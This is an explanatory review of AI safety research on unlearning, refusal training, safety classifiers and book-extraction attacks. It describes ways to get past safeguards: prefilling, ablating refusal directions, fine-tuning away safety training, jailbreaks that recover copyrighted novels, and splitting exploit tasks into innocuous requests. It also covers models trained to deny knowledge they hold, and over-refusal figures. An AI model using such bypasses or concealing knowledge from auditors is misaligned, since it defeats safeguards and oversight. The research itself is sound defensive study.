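Their first experiment shows that a model's outputs reveal little about what it could relearn. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to give almost exactly the same outputs as the English-only one, in both languages. No method that works on outputs could do much better. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

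They also used distillation, training a third model from random weights to copy the English-only model's outputs. The third model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

In practice, a developer has no perfectly filtered model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a new model, which starts with no knowledge and learns only from the unlearned model's output probabilities. Knowledge of Korean that remains in the old weights doesn't carry over unless it affects those probabilities. The unlearning still has to work well, because anything it fails to suppress can carry over.

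A second set of experiments showed this with arithmetic, where models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. RMU left the original model with 6.8% accuracy on the forgotten operations and only 62% on the others. With a method that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible, the accuracies were 1.3% and 80%. After distillation, the RMU version resisted relearning less well than the version made with the other method, but much better than RMU alone.

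Lee and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the forget set for up to 500 steps, trying several learning rates and counting only the most successful. In some cases, the distilled models relearned almost as slowly as models trained on perfectly filtered data. Distillation also needs labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

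The drawback is that distillation into a new model means training it from scratch. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed a version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it and then repairs it by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. Higher values of α made relearning slower but required more repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of training on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% as much computation.

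That estimate may be too favourable, because Lee and colleagues measured computation by counting training steps. In distillation, the old model must also process the text to produce the outputs being copied, which adds about a third to the computation for each step. If the steps are otherwise the same size, the true figure is roughly 80–107%. The developer has also paid to train the first model. But many companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and for them unlearning beforehand would add little to the cost.

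Results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO, with α = 0.25 and no noise, to Gemma 2 2B and attacked the resulting model in seven ways. UNDO made unlearning more resistant to these attacks on both biology and cybersecurity, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect that they repaired the model too little, since distillation used only 0.015% as much text as pretraining.

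## Training a model to refuse or withhold

Refusal training teaches a model to decline when someone asks for the laboratory technique but leaves the technique in the model, whereas unlearning is meant to remove it. An ordinary user may not notice the difference. It matters to a vaccine researcher who needs the technique and to an attacker who has the weights, because a model trained to refuse still contains it.

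### How developers train refusals

The simplest method is fine-tuning on examples. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, then trains the model to predict these responses using the same loss as in pretraining.

Preference training uses two answers to the same request and a label for the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns from these labels to score answers, and the developer trains the main model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and uses the pairs directly:

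L_DPO(θ) = −E[log σ(β · log(π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β · log(π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)))]

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, π_ref is the model before this training, β is a setting, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If x asks for the laboratory technique, y⁺ is a refusal and y⁻ is a set of instructions. The loss falls as the refusal gains probability relative to the instructions. Zhang and colleagues derived negative preference optimisation, a method for unlearning, from DPO.

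Newer models reason in writing before they answer, and developers can train them to apply a written policy at that stage. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training the models toward the values in a written constitution. A model that has learned the reasons for a rule should better handle requests unlike its training examples, but it can also accept a bad reason for an exception. Anthropic's reviewers found Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as a violent extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise.

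Too much refusal training makes a model refuse harmless requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures this cost in two small models. 

Training an eight-billion-parameter model only on adversarial requests cut the jailbreak success rate on one benchmark from 11.5% to 2.1–3.1%. But the model then refused 74–84% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, up from 20–22%. A three-billion-parameter model refused over 90% of them.

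### What refusal offers that removal does not

Removing a laboratory technique from a model's knowledge takes it away from everyone, including vaccine researchers, whereas a refusal can depend on the request and the person making it. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. The groups in between include work such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, which both criminals and professional security testers do. The two cases differ in who is doing the work and what authorisation they have.

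A model can't verify from a conversation whether a user is authorised. Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic therefore vets people outside the conversation. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to anyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the November versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

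Refusals also vary in how well they separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. In outside tests reported in *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genetic designs, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4% of toxin sequences and 6.6% of benign ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxin sequences but also 37.6% of the benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused almost nothing in either group.

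Developers can change some of this behaviour without training by editing the system prompt, the instructions a company places before each conversation. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful and harmless requests in seven languages, without the extra classifiers it uses in its products.

| Setting | Harmful requests answered safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 94.67% | 0% |
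| System prompt from Anthropic's chat app | 99.53% | 0.34% |

Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored almost two points below Opus 5 on harmful requests, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. In one case, it declined to name a dose for injection but described in detail how to make the injection safer. Anthropic graded such answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. Even so, these answers show that a response can contain a refusal and still give some of the information.

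### Refusals and the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mainly changed how a model begins its answer, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B before any safety training, and 68.6% of its answers were harmful. When they made every answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. A model that has learned ordinary English tends to continue a refusal as a refusal, so safety training can succeed by changing only the opening.

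Qi and colleagues then compared the trained and untrained versions of the model on harmful answers, token by token. The two versions' predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less after that. This leaves the model open to prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the start of the answer. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

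The training data helps explain this. People who write example refusals usually refuse from the start, rather than beginning with dangerous instructions and then stopping. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so the training rarely penalises what would follow one. Qi and colleagues added training examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made the models more resistant to several attacks.

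Later work suggests that the problem persists with standard preference training but that developers can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that introduces training examples in stages. Averaged across three models, the staged version suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO. It also resisted prefilling better.

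After a model has failed to refuse, its activations can still indicate that its answer is harmful. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a program inserts into a half-finished answer the markers that normally open an assistant's turn, then reads the model's activations there. The signal that the answer is harmful becomes clearer as the answer gets longer. The model may keep writing, but a developer could use the signal to stop it.

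### One direction or several

Refusal also appeared to have a simple mechanism inside the model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction in activation space by subtracting the model's average activations for requests it answered from its average for requests it refused. Removing this direction largely disabled refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

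*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same approach to two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. It also finds that a model refuses less when it has to answer with a single letter. A multiple-choice test such as WMDP can therefore reveal hazardous knowledge that a model would refuse to explain.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarises findings from 2025 that families of directions, rather than just one, can control refusal, and that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

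In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) reconcile some of these results. They calculated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. Many of the directions were far apart, but strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal.

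Removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but the model still refused about 30–50% of the requests that were vague or beyond its abilities. Removing a direction calculated from all 11 kinds of refusal together suppressed refusals much more broadly. Refusal therefore has more internal structure than Arditi and colleagues' title suggests, but a single change can still disable most of it. Joad and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier with seven to nine billion weights, so their results may not hold for the largest models of late 2026.

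### How quickly fine-tuning removes refusals

In 2023, Qi and co-authors showed that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples, or even on harmless data, can weaken a model's refusals. In 2024, Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples and measured how often Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning steps | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
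| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

The attack changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens, which is also where safety training had changed them most.

The cost was low for larger models too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews one experiment from this period that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing time, and another that removed protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service. According to *Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes a defence for open-weight models, a more recent method of removing protections needs only one unlabelled prompt and preserves the model's usefulness.

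Undoing a data filter can also cost less than $100, but the attacker needs text about the withheld subject. An attacker who removes refusals doesn't have to teach the model any virology, because the model still contains that knowledge. Refusal training is therefore much weaker than filtering against someone who has the weights but not the expertise to assemble the right papers.

Counting refusals can exaggerate the damage. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) examined 91,090 responses to harmful requests, mostly to study the effects of fine-tuning on a few samples. An automatic check for refusals and a safety classifier disagreed about 10.6% of them. In 92% of these disagreements, the check found no refusal but the classifier rated the response safe. The figures in the table above avoid this problem because Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether each answer was harmful. But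 a harmful answer from a small model may still be too inaccurate to help anyone.

Qi and colleagues also designed a form of fine-tuning that preserves more of a model's refusals by limiting how much the first few tokens of its responses can change. A company can impose this on customers who fine-tune a closed model through its service, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights can use ordinary fine-tuning instead.

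### Models trained to keep a secret

A refusal to give out a phone number resembles keeping a secret, since the model may have the number and decline to reveal it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested how well models can do this. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

- The first gave hints about a secret word but never said the word.
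- The second followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing what the instruction was.
- The third gave advice suited to a user of one gender but denied knowing the user's gender.

The auditor was a smaller language model. It was told what kind of secret to look for and given the evidence each technique produced. It got one guess at the word or the gender, and five guesses at the instruction.

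The two most successful techniques used only text. One supplied the start of the model's answer, and the other had the model continue the user's side of the conversation. Both uncovered the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time, although random guessing would get the gender right half the time. Ordinary adversarial questions worked much less well because Cywiński and colleagues had trained the models to resist them.

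Nearly every technique failed to uncover the secret word. The training had strongly suppressed that one English word, and the auditor succeeded more often when it could get the word in another language. This is a general problem with suppression, since a model may withhold one form of a fact and give another.

Access to the model's internals helped less. The auditor could see words or features that tools had extracted from the activations partway through the model. For direct questions, this improved the auditor's guesses about the instruction and the gender, but only slightly improved its guesses about the word. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret then. The tools were more useful in ordinary conversations, where the model needed the secret to answer.

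These results depended on the training data. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models on little besides the secret, which left unusually clear traces in the activations. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, reading the activations became less effective.

These secrets came from a single short fine-tuning run, so a phone number memorised in pretraining might be easier or harder to find. The successful text techniques also require the user to write part of the model's side of the conversation, which most chat apps don't allow. A company can prevent its customers from doing this, but not people who run the model themselves.

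### Classifiers around closed models

Besides training models to refuse, companies run classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content. The theorems on filters rule out a perfect filter, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. The practical questions are how much dangerous content a classifier catches and how often it blocks harmless work.

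Anthropic's first system of this kind added 23% to the computation needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage replacement. A lightweight probe reads the model's activations during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which considers the request and the answer together. Anthropic reports that this adds about 1% to the computation. The new system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and in about 1,700 hours of testing no attack obtained full answers to all eight target questions.

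Anthropic now blocks more because its models are more capable. At launch in June 2026, Fable 5's safeguards interrupted less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This rate isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, because a session can include many requests and the newer safeguards cover more subjects. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it.

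Developers can update classifiers quickly without changing the main model. Days after the launch, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. That figure covers only the reported technique and gives little evidence of how well the classifier blocks others.

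In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The public model still doesn't answer professional questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so a vaccine researcher has to apply for access to a less restricted version.

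The most recent detailed tests are of Fable 5.1. Its classifiers reached the maximum score on Anthropic's own set of harmful cybersecurity examples. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and obtained useful information on two, both dual-use.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 produce working exploits. It never succeeded with Fable alone. But in four sessions, the testers divided the task into harmless-looking requests and produced an exploit with help from a weaker model. Glukhov and colleagues measured the same weakness on biology and chemistry questions. Anthropic expects that weaker models could get similar results on their own, which would make these cases less serious, but the testers' work doesn't establish that.

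Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, and its protection lies mostly outside them, in classifiers that send cybersecurity tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5.1 took full control in 222 of 410 attempts with its safeguards off, while Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

Anyone who downloaded those weights would get the abilities of Mythos without the classifiers. Even the probe that reads the model's activations is a separate component that the company has to run. A developer could distribute the probe with an open-weight model, but users could choose not to run it. The trained refusals would come with the weights, but users could remove them.

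### The government test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's cybersecurity abilities. CAISI (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

The institutes didn't publish a refusal rate, so K3 may still decline some requests. They also gave it tasks from security tests, which a model might reasonably treat differently from a request by someone who admits to a crime. But Fable's classifiers are meant to block exploit development even when a professional asks for it, and K3 had no equivalent safeguard.

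K3's limited abilities were a greater obstacle. It never took full control in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The institutes tested the US models with their outer safeguards off, so these results compare the models' abilities rather than how well their developers protect them.

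The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Fable's classifiers may have contributed to the gap. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's answers. Because the classifiers block advanced offensive answers, training data taken from Fable would contain few of them. If this is right, the classifiers in effect filtered another company's training data, but the allegation is unproven and K3 may simply be a weaker model.

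Moonshot can add refusals to a new version, but not to the copies of K3 that people already have. AISI warns that the growing abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The effects of the data filtering Moonshot used for Kimi K3.1 Pro, by contrast, stay in the weights when someone downloads them.

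## What extraction attacks recover from models trained not to recite

Developers train assistants not to recite copyrighted books or private details, much as they train them to refuse dangerous requests, and some also filter the output. Neither method removes memorized text from the model's weights, and extraction attacks show how much of it an outsider can still recover. Most recent evidence concerns novels, because researchers can buy the book and compare it with the model's output word by word.

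### Measuring extraction from an assistant

The usual extraction test gives a model 50 tokens from a training passage and checks whether it produces the next 50. This works on a model that simply continues text. An assistant tends to reply to the prefix instead, as Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues note in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), so the test can miss a passage that the model's weights still contain.

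ChatGPT was trained not to recite, unlike GPT-2, which gave out a person's phone number in 2020. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used a divergence attack on ChatGPT, a type of prompt that makes a model stop following its instructions. The longest string Nasr's team recovered word for word was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to Ahmed and colleagues. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) found that a model under this kind of attack is unusually uncertain about its next token just before it starts to recite, and they used this to build stronger attacks on open-weight models.

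Counting only exact matches misses text that a reader would still call copied. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, also counted near copies. They used a threshold of 0.75 on BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share. In the worst case, this doubled the number of passages counted as memorised. They chose the threshold by looking at examples, and they warn that it probably includes some passages that aren't copies and misses others that are.

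### Books from four production models

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Eleven of the books were under US copyright. Their continuation attack gave the model only a book's opening words and required it to supply the rest.

A long recitation nearly always contains slips, so they allowed small gaps between matching stretches but didn't count the words in the gaps. They then counted only passages with at least 100 matching words in the same order as in the book. This misses some real copying, but the passages it does count are very unlikely to be coincidence.

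Gemini and Grok complied with the request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers used a jailbreak that tries random variations of a request. The table shows the best run for each model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
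| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

The costs leave out the jailbreak, which was cheap. The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them by risk.

This book was also unusually easy to extract. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that, according to earlier work, Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorised, but most of their runs recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of four books: this one, *1984*, and the out-of-copyright *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. None of the models got past the opening of *The Duchess War*.

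A low percentage of a book can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 produced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that is about 3,700 words. A low percentage can also understate what a model has memorised. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but the researchers found other memorised passages when they started from later chapters of the books they tested.

As a control, they tried the same attack on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. The attack failed at the first step every time. For *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the right characters and events, but they scored zero because they contained no long copied passage.

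The companies have since released newer models, so these results don't show what assistants in late 2026 would recite. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies about the attack in September 2025, and three months later it still worked on some systems.

### Fine-tuning on another author's novels

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning instead of jailbreaks. They divided novels into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to write each excerpt from its summary. They then gave the models summaries of 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data. For 51 of these books, by 32 authors, the models had been fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami.

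Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote passages that followed the plot in its own words and never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words of a book. After fine-tuning, single answers contained more than 460 consecutive words from books by authors other than Murakami. Liu and colleagues reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

Fine-tuning on randomly chosen authors or on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, gave results similar to fine-tuning on Murakami's novels. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had much less effect. Liu and colleagues think this is because Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the models' pretraining data and the machine-written stories were not. On their view, training on text from a model's pretraining data restores its recall of other texts.

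Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B from both before and after the training that makes it an assistant, so the study could follow the change more closely in this model. By the study's measure, the earlier version reproduced up to 92.0% of a book, while the assistant reproduced 10.5–24.5%. Fine-tuning the assistant on Murakami's writing raised this to 49.7–80.3%.

### Cooper's objections

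Cooper, who worked with Ahmed on the earlier study, published a critique in September 2026 after people involved in copyright lawsuits began asking about the paper. Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction but rejects the figure of 85–90%.

That figure is book memorisation coverage, the share of the book's words that appear in the models' answers as part of a run of five or more words. A run counts if it matches text anywhere in the book. The program takes 100 answers for each excerpt, so the models write about 100 times as much text as the book contains.

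A five-word match is much shorter than the 37 or so words researchers usually require, and a phrase such as "two cups on the table" can match by coincidence. Cooper found 24 book-and-model combinations with coverage between 20% and 51% in which no answer matched more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was meant to reproduce.

The summaries can also reveal the book's wording. Each is about half as long as its excerpt and describes events in the same order. In Cooper's invented example, a summary mentions that Frodo and his companion Sam decide to go down to a marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which matches eight words of the book, though it may never have been trained on the book. Liu and colleagues discount any run of five words that the summary and the answer share, but they share none in this example.

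After fine-tuning on machine-written stories, GPT-4o still had a coverage of 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which an earlier version of the paper described as near-zero extraction. If that score means almost no extraction in a control, it can't mean that a fifth of a book was extracted in another experiment. Cooper also doubts the explanation based on pretraining, because fine-tuning on real novels may just make a model better at turning a summary into the kind of sentence novelists write.

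Liu and colleagues argue that such output could substitute for buying the book. Cooper estimates that the answers from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book. For that price, a reader would get fragments mixed with invented text and would still need a copy of the book to write the summaries and order the fragments.

### What the current version of the paper settles

The current version adds some of the information Cooper found missing, including the lengths of the matching passages. The table shows how much of the coverage comes from passages of each length.

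| Length of passage | Fine-tuned on Murakami, tested on other authors | Fine-tuned and tested on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Most of the coverage therefore consists of the short matches that Cooper objected to. Average coverage for the Murakami models was 48.5%, so passages of at least 50 words make up roughly 2.7% of a typical book, and passages of at least 20 words make up about 5.7%. The share that meets the usual 37-word standard is between those two figures.

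Coverage is much higher for a few very popular books. For GPT-4o, passages of at least 50 words cover 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. For Gemini, they cover 41.6% of *Sapiens*. These totals combine many answers, but they are strong evidence that the models have memorised large parts of those books.

The paper now estimates how much coverage arises by chance. When Liu and colleagues compared books with answers that the models had written for unrelated books, average coverage was 11.1%. This is well below the main results, but it doesn't measure leakage from the summaries, because the summaries described the wrong book. It therefore doesn't replace the control Cooper had asked for, which was to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training ended. The summaries would then describe the right book, but the models couldn't have memorised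 its text. The paper's main text mentions cost only to explain that GPT-4o was the only model tested without fine-tuning because testing more than 80 books was expensive.

Another new test checks directly for leakage. Across 73,170 excerpt-model pairs, how much a summary overlapped with its excerpt had almost no correlation with the length of the longest passage the model reproduced. But the test uses only the longest match for each excerpt, so it provides little evidence about the many short matches that make up most of the coverage.

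Better evidence against leakage is that 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches of more than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one summarized. The summary is very unlikely to have supplied those words. This also means that someone who fine-tunes a model to imitate an author's style could publish copied sentences without having asked for them.

The claim that fine-tuning recovers 85–90% of a book is true only as a count of scattered phrases, but the finding about long passages holds up. The models were fine-tuned on Murakami's novels, which don't contain several hundred consecutive words of *Twilight*, so they must have learned those words earlier, and training them as assistants had only suppressed them. The Llama comparison also supports this conclusion. It relies on the disputed measure, but 92% is far above anything chance produced.

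The distinction between removal and suppression may matter in court. Two US judges found that training on books can be fair use, and both noted that the authors who sued had not shown substantial copying in the models' outputs. But a German court ruled that text memorised in a model's weights can itself be an infringing copy, a decision that was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues described it. If other courts agree, a model could contain an infringing copy of a book even if it never recites the book.

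### A decoder that never copies word for word

A developer can also block copied text as the model writes it. Ippolito and colleagues built MemFree decoding, which guarantees that the model won't output any ten-token sequence in a stored list from the training data. Before the model adds a token, the program checks whether that token would complete a listed sequence. If it would, the program sets the token's probability to zero, so the model outputs a different one.

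The list is a Bloom filter, a compact record that sometimes flags a sequence it doesn't contain but never misses one it does. The model therefore can't output any ten-token sequence on the list. The filter shrank from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6 when it stored only sequences that occur repeatedly in the Pile. In the experiments, the list contained sequences that occur at least ten times.

The guarantee held, but the models still leaked the text. When the filter blocked a token, they often continued with a misspelling, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and", and then returned to the original wording. Ippolito and colleagues tested models with 125 million to six billion weights. The filter made the output less similar to the training text, but the average BLEU score stayed around 0.6 even in the largest model. In a few cases, the filtered output was closer to the original than the unfiltered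 output.

GitHub's Copilot, a commercial product that suggests computer code, had the same weakness. Its option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code stopped it from completing a well-known function from the video game *Quake*. But when the prompt used French variable names, Copilot wrote out the rest of the function with French names.

MemFree's guarantee would do little to protect the phone number. If each digit is a token, the filter could block the ten digits in a row, but the model could write them with hyphens and reveal just as much. A number that appears on only one page wouldn't even be on the shortened list. The bound in differential privacy avoids this problem because it covers every possible result of training, including a model that writes the number with hyphens.

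Gemini 2.5 Pro also has a filter for copied text. When Liu and colleagues tested the model, it often returned an empty answer with a notice identifying the book and the position of the copied passage. They infer that Google keeps copies of those books in the system that runs the model. Even with the filter, Gemini produced some of the longest passages in their study.

### Repetition, model size and duplicates

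Models are much more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, as several earlier studies cited by Ippolito and colleagues found. Training on each extra copy can make the same tokens more probable. Repetition probably explains why popular books are easier to extract. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and its average coverage.

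Larger models memorise more, probably because they have more capacity to store details that help with only a few passages. In Ippolito and colleagues' tests, Google's PaLM with 540 billion weights recited far more than the version with 62 billion. But size isn't the only factor, because two versions of GPT-3, reportedly the same size, differed considerably in what they recited.

Deduplication, the obvious remedy for repetition, removes repeated text from the training data. It takes little compute compared with private training, and it makes a differential privacy guarantee more useful, since that guarantee weakens with each additional copy of a text. But a model may still recite the remaining copy. GPT-2 recited some text that appeared in only one document.

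Deduplication that removes only exact copies also misses copies that differ slightly. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the longest passages they had extracted. An exact search missed an average of 61% of a book's passages, but this fell to 26% when they ignored capitalization and punctuation. Some copies differed only in having curly quotation marks instead of straight ones.

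They take the passages that were still missing as evidence that the models trained on complete pirated books. This is plausible, since 80 of the 81 books appear in one or both of two well-known pirate collections, but the search is weak evidence for it. One passage they list as missing does appear on a website in the collection they searched, where formatting breaks it up.

Deduplication helps protect a phone number if the training data contains several copies of the page that lists it, but not if there is only one copy. It does almost nothing to keep out a laboratory technique that different pages describe in different words.

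## From removing facts to removing capabilities

A researcher who extracts a novel from a model can check the output against the book, but there is no comparable text to check a skill against. For example, a model that can write exploits for software flaws writes a new one for each flaw, and its training data may not contain any of them.

Work on private records and copyrighted text supports four rules for designing a safeguard. The developer should define exactly what the safeguard protects, assume that an attacker has the weights, add up what leaks over many answers, and prefer a model that never learned the information to one that suppresses it. These rules all make sense for a phone number, but they hold less well for a skill that a model can build from harmless text.

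| | Phone number | Detail of a laboratory technique | Writing exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of target | Record | Fact | Capability |
| Source in the training data | One page, or copies of it | Specialist papers, in varying words | Mostly ordinary programming |
| How to test for it | Compare the digits | Ask a question with a known answer | Set tasks and count successes |
| What an attacker needs to restore it | The number itself | Papers that describe it | Practice tasks and a way to check the results |
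| Effect of pasting the missing information into the prompt | None worth having | Often enough to answer questions | Supplies details but not the skill |

### Deciding what to protect

A differential privacy (DP) guarantee is defined for a privacy unit, such as a sequence of 1,024 tokens. For the laboratory technique, a developer can at least collect papers on the subject and build a filter from them, as O'Brien and colleagues did. For exploit writing, it is hard to say which documents to collect. Bug reports, security patches and lessons on how programs use memory all teach a model how software fails, and programmers need all of them. Patches are especially hard to classify because the same few lines reveal a flaw and fix it.

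If the developer removes only explicit hacking guides from the training data, most sources of the skill remain, but removing everything that contributes to it would leave the model unable to program. Differential privacy doesn't solve this problem, because VaultGemma's group privacy bound is too weak to rule anything out once a group contains a dozen sequences.

The developer can instead define the performance it wants to prevent by choosing a set of tasks, the tools and hints the model gets, the number of attempts, and the highest success rate it will accept. Anyone with the tasks can then check whether the model exceeds that rate. But the developer can't tell from this definition which data to remove, and no known method can prove that a model will stay below the chosen rate on tasks outside the test.

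### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot reported the effects of removing security data from the training of a leading open-weight model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. According to Maier's summary of the post's cybersecurity section in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as this training grew. It traced the improvement to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the version it planned to publish, it removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

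Moonshot measured the effect on a private test, so outsiders can't repeat it. The tasks involve recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to write a working exploit. Moonshot also trained a version without the removal for comparison. The scores for the two other models come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

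| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The additional training raised the score by 57 points when Moonshot included the security data and by 48 points, about five-sixths as much, when Moonshot removed it.

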